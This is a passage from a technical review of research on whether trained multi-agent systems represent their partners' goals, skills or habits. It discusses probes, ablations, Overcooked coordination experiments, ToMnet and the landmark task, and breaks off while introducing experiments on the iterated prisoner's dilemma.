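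$$P_{ss'}(a) = \sum_b \pi_B(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

The theorem applies to the left-hand side. If the next state shows what the partner did, a general agent must know how often the partner makes each move in each state. The agent then knows the partner's habits but not necessarily its goals, since a partner that goes left to fetch firewood and one that goes left for no reason can produce the same transition probabilities.

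We can treat a partner's hidden, varying goal as an unobserved part of the state, which seems to be the case that Cifuentes covers. The proof still requires every state to be reachable from every other. If the partner's goal never changes, no action leads from "partner wants left" to "partner wants right", so the theorem doesn't apply. It can apply if the partner draws a new goal from time to time, but the agent must then be good at unusual goals, such as getting the partner to step right on at most three of the next ten occasions when it wants to go right. To succeed, the agent would need to know how partners with each goal behave, but a cook rewarded for soup is never given such a goal. Even an agent that is given one can make its choice at the start and ignore everything it sees afterwards, so it needn't work out what its partner wants now.

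*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a more useful result for this purpose, about an agent facing a hidden factor that stays fixed throughout an episode, as a partner's goal might. If two values of this factor require different actions in the same visible state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible under both must have different memories in the two cases.

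In the example of the two posts, suppose the agent picks the correct post 80% of the time whichever goal the partner has. It then picks a given post 80% of the time under one goal and 20% under the other. Since the visible state is the same, only the agent's memory can account for the difference. The distributions of its memory under the two goals must therefore differ by at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

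This argument assumes that the agent performs well with each kind of partner, but training usually rewards average performance. If its partner usually goes left, an agent that always goes right can score well without any information about the partner's goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version for average performance. If an agent's memory treats two histories alike, the agent must incur a loss on tasks where those histories call for opposite, confident bets, and the loss grows with how often such tasks occur. The memory need not include distinctions that no task tests.

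Yamin and colleagues tested their prediction in a corridor ending in a fork, where the controls for up and down were swapped in half the episodes. Agents with memory reached the correct end in 75% to 88% of episodes, compared with 19% for an agent without memory. At the first visit to the fork, when no agent had any evidence, a linear probe of their internal activity could not detect whether the controls were swapped. After an agent tried one arm and returned to the fork, the probe was right 97% to 100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% for the one without. The hidden factor in this experiment was whether the controls were swapped, but the proof applies in the same way to a partner's goal.

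*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments (2022)* describes a similar pattern in networks trained by reward. During training, their hidden states came to contain more information about the hidden variables that mattered for control and less about those that didn't.

A partner that is learning breaks the assumption that transition probabilities never change. The best action in the same observed state then varies over time, as *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems (2026)* points out. Treating the partner's whole policy as part of the hidden state might restore the assumption, since Kim and colleagues describe learning as a chain of policies in which each depends on the one before. But those policies have continuous parameters, so the number of states would no longer be finite. The partner may also never return to an earlier policy once it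 has learned something, which would make some states unreachable.

### A counter that predicts as well as a goal model

The remaining question is what form the information takes. Suppose a partner wants to reach a post on the left or the right, with even odds, and steps towards it 80% of the time. After two steps right, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it wants the right post as

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^2}{0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2} \approx 0.94.$$

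The chance of another step right is $0.94 \times 0.8 + 0.06 \times 0.2$, or about 0.76.

A program with no reference to goals can make the same prediction by keeping a count $d$ of right steps minus left steps and looking up the answer. This works because each step right multiplies the odds on the right post by four and each step left divides them by four, so the odds are always $4^d$ to 1.

| Right steps minus left steps | Probability that the partner wants right | Chance that the next step is right |
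|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Any perfect predictor must have the information in the middle column, because subtracting 0.2 from its prediction and dividing by 0.6 gives the probability that the partner wants right. Trained networks acquire this kind of information. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found that transformers trained only to predict the next symbol in a sequence represent probabilities over the hidden states of the process that generated it, and that a linear readout can recover those probabilities.

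A linear probe would succeed on the counter too, since the log odds are $1.39d$. An intervention that changed the count from 2 to −2 would also shift the predictions exactly as if the partner's goal had changed. The count is a goal model in a minimal sense, because it carries information about the partner's goal and the agent can use it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, raises the general problem that a model recovered from an agent may be expressed in variables other than the agent's own.

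The two predictors differ when the same goal requires different moves. Suppose that, after two steps right, the partner enters a room with crossed passages, where the route to each post begins on the opposite side. The counter still gives a 0.76 chance of a step right. A predictor that assigns a 0.94 probability to the right post and works out the route gives a 0.76 chance of a step left.

An agent can be good at many goals in one fixed environment without the second kind of predictor, but it may need one to cope with changes to the environment. Levine explains an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that still do well when someone alters how parts of their environment work. Such an agent's responses are enough to work out a causal model of whatever affects its reward, which could include how a partner's goal and the layout together produce the partner's moves. But the theorem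 assumes that the agent knows what has been altered and that its own decision doesn't change the other variables that affect its reward. It also doesn't establish whether the agent represents the causal model internally.

The mathematics therefore supports a limited claim about goal models. When a partner's goal changes which action is best, an agent that does well with every kind of partner must retain information that distinguishes the goals. Experiments have to show whether ordinary training produces such agents, and whether what they retain is more like a count or more like a goal that they can apply in a new room.

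### The agent's own goals

Inverse planning takes an agent's world model as known and recovers its goals. Richens and colleagues present their method as a counterpart that takes the goals as known and recovers the world model. Since the experimenter supplies the goals, the result can't show what the agent would pursue if left to choose. For example, an agent told to light the stove and one told to keep it unlit both need to know how often it lights.

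## Networks trained to predict what other agents will do

An agent trained only on its own results benefits from modeling another agent's goal only when its own best action depends on that goal. Researchers can remove this condition by training a network directly to predict what the other agent will do. They define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

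In the example of the partner who goes to the left post 90% of the time, a cue that was right 80% of the time didn't help an agent choose its own post. An agent trained to predict the partner's choice instead gives each post a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the post the partner chose. Its lowest possible average loss is 0.33 without the cue and 0.25 with it. Training on this loss therefore rewards using the cue, even though the cue doesn't help the agent choose a post. The other three conditions for rewarding a goal model still apply.

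### An observer that never acts

Much of this work goes back to *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ToMnet, a network trained to watch agents in gridworlds and predict their behaviour. It has three parts. The character net condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, the character embedding. The mental state net does the same for the current episode so far. The prediction net uses both outputs and the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next action, the object it will eventually take and the squares it will visit. Training adjusts all three parts together to improve these predictions.

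In the experiment on goals, each grid had random walls and four coloured objects. Every agent had fixed preferences among the objects, received a small penalty for each step and planned perfectly. The ToMnet was given one move from each of up to ten past episodes, then predicted what the agent would do in a new maze. Without any past moves, it didn't favour any object in its predictions. With a few, it predicted that the agent would head for its favourite object, or for the only one it could reach if walls blocked the others. Counting past moves wouldn't have been enough to make these predictions, because the walls and objects were in new places. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character embedding to two numbers, agents with different favourites ended up in different regions of it, even when the network was trained only to predict the next action.

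The ToMnet also learned to take movement penalties into account. In one version, a fifth of the agents were penalized so heavily for each step that they generally took whatever object was nearest. If an agent had made a long trip to the orange object, the ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere in a new maze, but if the agent had taken a green object close by, the ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take something close by again. Inverse planning gives the same answers, but nobody had programmed the ToMnet with a planner or a choice rule.

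For the false-belief test, the observed agents were trained networks that could see only a five-by-five window. They had to visit a certain square before going to their favourite object, and when they reached it, the objects sometimes swapped places. Agents that saw the swap stopped heading for the old location, while those that didn't still went there. The ToMnet saw the whole grid and still predicted both patterns, although it somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agent. It made similar predictions even when its training had included no swaps, probably because it already had to track which objects an agent had seen. As in the animal studies, though, a learned rule such as "agents go where their favourite was last in view" would produce the same predictions.

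The ToMnet never acted in these mazes and had no reward to pursue. What it learned about others' preferences counts as a goal model, but the experiments did not test how an agent would use such information to choose its own actions. Rabinowitz and colleagues called testing this an important next step.

### Models inside agents that act

An acting agent already has one model of how goals lead to actions, namely its own policy. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this policy to infer the goals of others. Their network takes as input the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess about the other's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and looks for the goal that best explains the move it has just seen:

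$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z} \; \log \pi\left(a_{\text{other}} \mid s_{\text{other}}, z, z_{\text{self}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, $z$ is a candidate goal for the other player, and $z_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own goal. The procedure is inverse planning with the agent's own policy as the planner. Errors in predicting the other player change only the guess at that player's goal, while the network's weights are trained on reward.

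In one game used by Raileanu and colleagues, each of two players has a secret colour. Both gain when either collects coins in one of their two colours, and both lose when either collects coins in a third colour. The researchers compared their method, in which a network uses its own policy to infer its partner's goal, with two networks trained to predict the partner's next action. Those two networks predicted the action with about 50% accuracy when there were five to choose from, but they collected as many coins of the third colour as of the partner's. The network that used its own policy collected significantly more of the partner's. Across three games, it identified the right goal in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes.

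The prediction loss had therefore produced fairly good predictions without producing a goal model that the agent could use. The successful method had more built into it, since its designers supplied the list of possible goals and a dedicated input for the other player's goal. It also assumes that the other player would act as the agent would in the same position. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) keeps this assumption but trains a separate network to infer goals. The network learns from the agent's own behaviour, where the correct goal is always known, and is then applied to other agents.

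Another approach is to give the network labelled examples of intentions. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. They trained ten partners with randomly varied extra rewards, grouped those that worked well together, and trained a specialist policy for each group. They also trained one intention module per group and a general one for all partners. During play, the agent finds the group whose module agrees best with the general one and uses that group's specialist policy. In six of seven kitchens, this method matched or beat a single policy trained with all ten partners when the agent played with unfamiliar partners who could see the whole kitchen.

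The modules learn less than the word "intention" suggests. A partner's intention at each moment is just the next thing it does with an object, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. When Ni and colleagues replaced the intentions with the game's six basic actions, average performance was similar, though the detailed intention labels did best. Recognising a partner's type may therefore require little more than recognising its behaviour.

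If the partner is a language model that reasons in words before it acts, its reasoning can supply the labels. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) had a language model play alongside a copy of itself. They summarised the partner's reasoning as ten vectors of internal activity and trained the first agent to produce the same vectors from its own view of the game, with no reward for playing well. Its average Overcooked score rose from 94.7 to 106.7, compared with 117.7 for an agent told the partner's intent and next action. When asked which of six subtasks the partner was pursuing, the trained agent was right 62.3% of the time, up from 53.0% before training. The best rival method scored 60.3%, a difference of only six questions out of 300.

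### Cross-Environment Co-Play

Labels and private reasoning are seldom available, but an agent can always check a prediction of what it will see next. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of prediction into a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play.

Training has two stages. In the first, several agents each learn to play with a copy of themselves in a wide range of randomly generated kitchens. They develop different conventions. In one kitchen, for example, some tend to circulate clockwise and others anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues also save early and intermediate versions of each agent to serve as less skilled partners. In the second stage, all these agents stop learning, and a new agent, the cooperator, trains with them across many kitchens.

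The cooperator's network summarises everything it has seen so far in a hidden state $z_t$. One part of the network uses $z_t$ to choose an action $a_t$. Another takes $z_t$ and $a_t$ and predicts the next state of the game, $s_{t+1}$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\right].$$

Training maximises the game's reward minus a multiple of this loss. The next state depends on the cooperator's action, the rules of the kitchen and the partner's action. The network already has the cooperator's action and can learn the rules, so much of the remaining uncertainty is about the partner. If the partner is holding an onion at a pot, for example, the network can't predict how many onions will be in the pot without predicting whether the partner will drop this one in.

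Suppose half of all partners would drop the onion and half would walk away. A network that can't tell them apart has an average loss of at least 0.69 on this prediction, while one that can identify the partner from earlier behaviour can reduce that to zero. But if two partners with different goals would both drop the onion, telling them apart doesn't reduce the loss at this step.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people, each of whom played Overcooked with six AI agents in random order. The cooperator earned significantly more than the other five agents in both kitchens, even though four of them had trained there and it had not. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

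Removing the prediction loss clearly reduced performance when independently trained cooperators played with each other. This is the best evidence that the loss itself helps. The test with people doesn't isolate the loss's effect, because none of the six agents was a cooperator trained without it.

Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from the agent's hidden state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The probe did better than chance and improved as each episode went on. They found no such information with the probe in an agent trained only with copies of itself, but that agent lacked both the prediction loss and the varied partners, so either could explain the difference. In games with people, the same probe's predictions loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience the players reported.

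The cooperator's behaviour also varied with the partner's skill. In one situation, one pot needed one onion and a nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the cooperator tended to put its onion in the nearer pot, which the partner could then fill. With a beginner, it more often walked to the farther pot and completed that soup itself.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden state captures broad skill rather than a partner's specific intentions. This is expected, since all the training partners in Overcooked had learned to earn the same reward for delivering soup. Another game they used is a better place to look for a goal model, because the partner may go to either of two locations and the cooperator must go to the same one. In that game, when both the partner and the locations were new, the cooperator scored about twice as much as an agent trained only with copies of itself.

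### Habits, unfamiliar agents and the agent's own aims

A prediction loss rewards any information that improves prediction, whether it concerns goals, skill or habit. What Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet learned depended on the agents it observed. When they trained it on agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities, its character embedding sorted the agents by their most frequent past action. This is similar to predicting a partner's steps by counting its past actions, without reference to goals. On another population, ToMnet separated agents that followed walls on their left from those that followed walls on their right, a habit the researchers hadn't noticed. It represented preferences among objects when the agents behaved differently because of those preferences.

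Even behaviour that looks purposeful can be predicted without modelling an explicit goal. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short programs that would reproduce an agent's observed actions, then weighted the programs using Bayes' rule. When people acted out ten routines in a gridworld, the programs predicted their next actions about as well as other people did, and better than a method that infers goals and beliefs. The test favoured programs because the participants were following scripts. Human observers were much better than the programs at predicting some tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, which requires knowing what the person is trying to achieve.

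Prediction can also fail for kinds of agents or situations absent from training. The ToMnet predicted random agents less well if they were more or less erratic than those it had trained on, though it could handle both after training on a mixture. *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark modelled on experiments with infants, tested an extended version of the ToMnet, which was reasonably accurate when the test resembled its training but had trouble with new physical situations. A model with planning and physics built in did better. However, Sivakumaran and colleagues' agent also did better than the untrained model when paired with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model it had never trained with. Training with a prediction loss can therefore produce knowledge that transfers to new partners, but a low loss on familiar partners doesn't guarantee it.

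Adding a prediction loss leaves the agent's reward unchanged. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) instead makes accurate prediction of others' beliefs part of the reward. This gives an agent a reason to seek out situations where others' beliefs are easy to predict, or to act in ways that make them easier to predict.

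The test used a game where a team tries to stay close to a secret target without revealing it to an adversary. The team's average score was 2.76 with the extra reward and 2.21 without it, and the adversary also did better when it received the reward instead. These preliminary results come from one simple game, with five training runs for each version.

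## Teammates trained only on task reward

An agent trained without a prediction loss learns only from its reward. Teams are the simplest setting for testing whether reward alone leads agents to model one another's goals, because all members receive the same reward and none gains by misleading the others.

### Three agents and three landmarks

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks on a flat surface. The team lost reward for every collision and for the distance between each landmark and its nearest agent. Each agent received its own position and velocity, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. It had no memory and didn't receive the others' velocities, so it couldn't see which way they were moving.

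Matiisen and colleagues trained the agents for 100,000 episodes and recorded another 4,000. For each of the 25 steps in an episode, they fitted a linear probe that used one agent's internal activity to predict which landmark another agent would be covering at the end. The probe was right 50% to 70% of the time when it used the first of the network's two hidden layers, against 33% by chance. It was less accurate with the second hidden layer or the raw observations, and close to chance with the agent's actions. They infer that the first layer makes the others' destinations more explicit, and that the second loses some of this information because it relates more to the agent's own next move.

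The probe beat chance even at the first step of an episode, so some of its accuracy probably came from the starting positions, because an agent that starts near a landmark is likely to end up there. Distance is not a linear function of coordinates, so a linear probe might do better on a hidden layer than on the observations even if the layer encoded only which agents were near which landmarks.

The agent's own plan could also account for part of the probe's success. If the three agents always finish at different landmarks, an agent's own destination rules out one landmark for each teammate. Guessing between the other two would then give 50% accuracy without any information about the teammate. The probe generally read an agent's own destination better than its teammates' destinations, so it could have used the agent's destination in this way. Accuracies in the upper part of the range are therefore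 better evidence that agents represent their teammates' goals.

### How training together removes the need for a goal model

Those probe results come from agents trained with a modified method. Under the standard method, agents developed favourite landmarks, and a probe could score well by always predicting the favourite. Matiisen and colleagues tested how agents trained the standard way would handle unfamiliar partners by replacing two of the three with agents that each went straight to a fixed landmark, whatever the others did. The table shows one training run, and the other runs followed a similar pattern.

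| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: how often it took this landmark in successful episodes with its usual teammates | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Agent 1: team's success when fixed partners left only this landmark free | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2: how often it took this landmark | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent 2: team's success when only this landmark was free | 28% | 75% | 2% |
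| Agent 3: how often it took this landmark | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Agent 3: team's success when only this landmark was free | 5% | 2% | 78% |

With its usual teammates, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes. When fixed partners left that landmark free, the team succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 48% for the original team. The team succeeded only 5% of the time when they left landmark 1 free, and 2% when they left landmark 2 free. Agent 3 could soon have seen which landmark was empty, so it didn't even need to infer a goal.

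The agents could do well in training without modelling each other because their teammates were predictable, like a partner who always goes to the left post. That partner's habit was part of the task, but these agents developed their habits themselves. As agent 3 settled on landmark 3, its teammates had less reason to watch it, and as they left landmark 3 alone, it had less reason to go anywhere else. The team's score therefore can't show whether agents are reading each other's intentions or have settled into a fixed division of labour.

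Agents 1 and 2 did not always divide landmarks 1 and 2 the same way. Each took its second choice of the two in about a quarter of successful episodes. When that second choice was the only landmark free, their teams succeeded 42% and 28% of the time, far more often than when only landmark 3 was free. So in this run the agents were most flexible about the choice that had varied during training.

Shuffling the agents' order at the start of each episode largely removed the problem. Without shuffling, the same numbers in an agent's input always described the same teammate, so the network could learn that whoever appeared in the last position would go to landmark 3. With shuffling, any teammate might appear in any position, so the agent had to respond to where its teammates were. Teams trained this way did about as well with fixed partners as with each other, even though shuffling had added no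 new partners.

Matiisen and colleagues also trained several versions of each agent and mixed them. This ensemble raised the team's score with its usual partners but didn't close the gap between that score and the score with strangers, which is surprising if variety is what matters. One possible reason is that all the versions of an agent still occupied the same position, so they could all favour the same landmark. If so, the partners varied in ways that made little difference to any agent's best choice.

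### What varied partners teach

Matiisen and colleagues concluded that agents need to train with a wide range of partners, but they knew of no general way to produce such a range. Later work has confirmed that partner diversity helps, but an agent can learn to work with unfamiliar partners without learning anything about them.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even depends only on the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Pairs that learn together settle on particular buttons, so Bob fails with a new Alice who prefers other ones. If Bob trains with an Alice who presses buttons at random, he learns to read the bulbs and guesses perfectly with every partner, without needing a model of Alice.

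To test whether the same thing happens in the cooking game Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in self-play, so each practised only with a copy of itself. They then paired agents from different training runs. For comparison, they trained another ten in self-play but started each practice episode from a situation that had come up when two different agents played together. These agents still trained only with copies of themselves. In two of the five kitchens, agents from different runs already worked well together. The table gives average scores for the other three.

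| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with a copy | Ordinary self-play: with a stranger | Added starting situations: with a copy | Added starting situations: with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Much of the trouble with new partners therefore came from unfamiliar situations. A partner that moves slightly differently, or leaves plates on an unusual counter, can put the agent in a situation it has never practised. The agent may then stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion. The same explanation fits agent 3 in the landmark task, because that agent had seldom practised with landmark 3 occupied.

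In ordinary Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, and an agent can work out a good joint plan from the current situation without remembering what its partner did. Better play with unfamiliar partners is stronger evidence of a partner model if the best action depends on something about the partner that the current situation doesn't reveal.

### A cook who can direct her partner

Mon-Williams and colleagues built this kind of dependence into Overcooked. Each partner had to wait between actions, with one delay for preparing ingredients and another for serving soup, and these delays differed between partners. The trained agent couldn't see the delays, but it had an extra action that set which job the partner worked on. To use this action well, it had to find out how quickly the partner did each job.

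The agent was a recurrent network, whose memory is a hidden state carried from one step to the next. It received a reward for each soup. Early in training it also received small, gradually shrinking rewards for putting onions in the pot and cooking them properly, but nothing in the reward referred to the partner's speed. The training delays were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and the test delays were 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. Delays of 2 and 3 occur in both sets, but the agent had not met any of the test partners during training.

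Across five small kitchens, agents trained with varied partners delivered more soups than agents trained with only one partner. They also delivered more than a network that had the same training but no memory. Familiarity with more situations can't easily explain this second result alone, since the two differed only in the ability to carry information forward. The agents with memory and varied training partners also gave sensible orders. The faster a new partner was at preparing ingredients than at serving, the more time it tended to spend on preparation, and this relationship was stronger than with the other two kinds of agent.

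A linear probe could read the partner's speeds from the agent's hidden state. At the start of an episode, before the agent had any evidence, the probe did no better than one trained on random numbers, but its accuracy rose as the episode went on. This suggests that the agent gathers the information from each new partner instead of relying on an average of past partners.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths, without signalling the change to the agent. The agent's rate of soup production recovered, and it moved the new partner to the other job. Its hidden states also came to resemble those from episodes in which it had worked with that type of partner from the start. Half of the training episodes had included a switch at an unpredictable time, so the agent had practised revising its estimate of its partner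 but could not have memorised when to do so.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that couldn't see their partners. They perceived only their own square, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients, and differed in how often they acted at random, not in how fast they worked. Blind agents trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode with new partners. Those trained with a single partner averaged 5.8, and those without memory averaged 1.08.

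The last figure is the least informative about partner models, because a blind cook without memory also can't remember where she has been or what she has put in the pot. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more relevant, but some of it may be due to unfamiliar situations, as in the self-play experiments. The evidence that the blind agents model their partners comes only from their scores, while for the sighted agents it also comes from probes.

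### Why influence over the partner matters

The main comparison in this study is between agents that can tell their partners which job to do and agents that can't. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained one variant with a single partner, and another with the full range of partners but no control over their jobs. They then had all the agents play with the same 46 partners and probed the agents' hidden states. Agents trained with both variety and control encoded the partner's speeds best. Agents with variety but no control encoded them worst, behind even those trained with only one partner.

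So variety alone did not produce a good partner model. The formula for the value of information gives a likely reason. Suppose a team makes ten soups when the partner does the job it is faster at and six when it does the other, and partners are equally likely to be faster at either. If the agent assigns the jobs, the team averages ten soups when the agent knows which job the partner is faster at and eight when it doesn't. If a coin toss decides the partner's job instead, and the agent's best response is always to do the other one, the team averages eight either way, so training does not favour finding out which job the partner is faster at.

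A partner's abilities can matter even when an agent cannot influence the partner. The blind agents could not give orders, but they could still benefit from knowing how reliable their partner was, because they might have to take over some of its work. An agent that does have control may also have no reason to consider its partner's abilities. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the agent itself faster, it settled on a policy that took no account of the partner.

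Agents without control encoded the partner's speeds worse than agents that had trained with only one partner, and the reason is less obvious. Any agent that keeps track of the kitchen will pick up some information about speed, because a fast partner fills pots sooner. Agents that trained with varied but uncontrollable partners may have learned to discard this information as irrelevant, as the recurrent networks described earlier did with variables that didn't matter for control.

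A probe might instead be detecting the agent's own decisions. An agent that gives orders has some record of them in its hidden state, and good orders reveal the partner's strengths. Suppose a partner has two different delays drawn from the five test values, and the agent always assigns it the job it does faster. Someone who knew nothing about the partner could guess its delay on a given job correctly 20% of the time, but someone who knew only the agent's order could be right 40% of the time by guessing the shortest of the five delays for the assigned job and the longest for the other. An agent that never gives orders has no such record, so a probe would do worse on it even if the agent had observed its partner just as carefully.

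The successful agents must have gathered some evidence about their partners, because they gave good orders to test partners they had never met. But that evidence might be only a running impression of how well the work is going. An agent could leave the partner on its current job while soups come quickly and try the other job when they slow down. This rule would favour the partner's stronger job and recover from a mid-episode switch. It is comparable to the counter that predicted a partner's steps as well as a goal model did until the layout changed.

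Comparing partners that should get the same order would help separate the two explanations. A partner with delays of 0 and 8 and one with delays of 2 and 10 are both better at the first job by the same margin, so a good agent should assign both to it. If a probe of the hidden state can still tell them apart, that state contains more than the agent's decision.

An agent that can give its partner orders also sees different evidence. It can try the partner on both jobs early in the episode, whereas without control the partner changed jobs only once, halfway through. This delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the hidden states of agents without control were the least organised by partner speed even in the last 50 steps, after they had seen both jobs.

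### Disrupting what teammates represent

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) altered their agents' internal activity to check whether the agents used what the probes had found, which neither Matiisen and colleagues nor Mon-Williams and colleagues did. Their team task was simpler. Two recurrent agents moved around on opposite sides of a barrier, each with a place to "poke" and a place to collect "water". In training, each agent first earned rewards by itself, and then the two had to poke within two steps of each other. The locations varied between trials, so an agent could not succeed by timing its own movements alone.

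Agents that got ahead of their partners learned to pause or move back until the partners caught up. The partner's position accounted for more of the activity in each network after the second phase than after the first. The partner was in view during both phases, but the reward depended on the partner only in the second. This fits the idea that reward determines what a network represents, although the agents had also trained for longer by then.

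Jiang and colleagues then identified two groups of units in the networks. "Hold" units were most active when the agent was near its poking place and the partner was far away, and "proceed" units when both were close. Removing proceed units cut the number of pokes by 73%. Removing hold units barely changed the number but led to more pokes without the partner. Removing random units had little effect, whether the researchers matched the number of units removed or the amount of network activity they accounted for.

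The agents therefore used these units to coordinate, but the units fall short of a goal model. Both agents always wanted the same thing, and each could see where the other was. The units also combine the two agents' positions in just the way needed to decide whether to poke, so they may be closer to the agent's own decision than to a description of its partner.

The same researchers trained pairs of mice to poke their noses into ports within 0.75 seconds of each other. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in social decisions, represented the partner's position, but much less so when an opaque divider hid the partner. Silencing the region for one second before a poke reduced success, while silencing it afterwards made no difference. The silencing affected many kinds of neurons at once, and Jiang and colleagues accept that the role of particular representations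 in mice remains untested. In artificial networks, researchers can choose exactly which units to remove.

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, obtained a comparable result with two rival agents, one of which earned rewards for colliding with the other. As one chased the other, some patterns of activity in their networks rose and fell together. Agents that had the same view but no reward for collisions showed almost none of this shared activity. Removing the shared activity from the chaser reduced collisions and the time the chaser kept its rival in view, compared with removing a similar amount of other activity. The result again concerns behaviour that the agent can see, such as approach and escape.

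The design of the network may also make a difference. *Learning to work with others*, a dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that when agents had two attention heads, the parts of a network that select what to focus on, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings without any instruction to do so. These agents coped better with new social situations than agents with a single head. However, the designers chose two heads because brains appear to separate information about oneself and others, so the architecture supplied some of the structure that Mon-Williams and colleagues had left to training.

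### From abilities to goals

A more demanding intervention would alter, rather than delete, the agent's representation of its partner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made a similar change to a single agent's plans in a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers used directions found by their probes to write a worse plan into the agent's internal state, then tested whether the agent would carry it out.

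The equivalent for Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents would be to write "fast at serving" into the hidden state of an agent whose partner is actually fast at preparing ingredients. If the agent uses that information, it should move the partner to serving. Researchers could avoid writing in the order itself by comparing hidden states from moments when the agent gave the same order to partners with different speeds. They could then add only the difference between those states and see whether the agent gave a new order.

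They would also need to let the game continue. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a changed action alters the history on which later decisions depend, so measuring only the next action can miss an intervention's effect on the whole interaction. Here, moving the partner to the wrong job would slow soup production and give the agent new evidence. An agent that tracks its partner's abilities should make the mistake, notice the poor results and correct itself.

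Even a successful edit would concern the partner's ability, not its goal. In Mon-Williams and colleagues' main experiments, the agent never had to infer which job its partner was trying to do, because the agent had chosen that job itself. The landmark task comes closer to requiring this inference, since teammates may be heading for different places, but the agents saw only positions and often avoided the need to infer goals by choosing favourite landmarks.

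Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens that make this kind of avoidance harder. The recipe changes, cooks see only part of the kitchen, and one may know which soup to make when the other doesn't. The cook who doesn't know can do well only by interpreting the other's behaviour, such as a demonstration of the recipe. Practising from a wider range of starting situations was not enough to solve these tasks. Some methods designed for coordination with strangers improved the scores, but all of them struggled in many kitchens, particularly where partners had to work out a shared way of signalling during play.

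## Players with conflicting interests: the prisoner's dilemma and poker

Players with conflicting interests can lose a great deal when others predict their moves, whereas teammates who share a reward lose nothing. Each opposing player may therefore have reason both to study the other and to be hard to predict.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play it 100 times in a row against the same opponent. The table gives your payoff in each round.

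| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You defect | 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns you one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both defect and get 0, though each would have got 1 if both had cooperated. In the repeated game, the best policy depends on how the opponent responds. Against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies your last move, always cooperating earns you 1 in every round, while always defecting earns you 2 in the first round and 0 from then on. Against an opponent that cooperates whatever you do, you do best by always defecting.

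### From identifying opponents to cooperating with them

Each of Weis and colleagues' agents was a recurrent network rewarded with its own payoff. It played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy made of five random numbers: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced.

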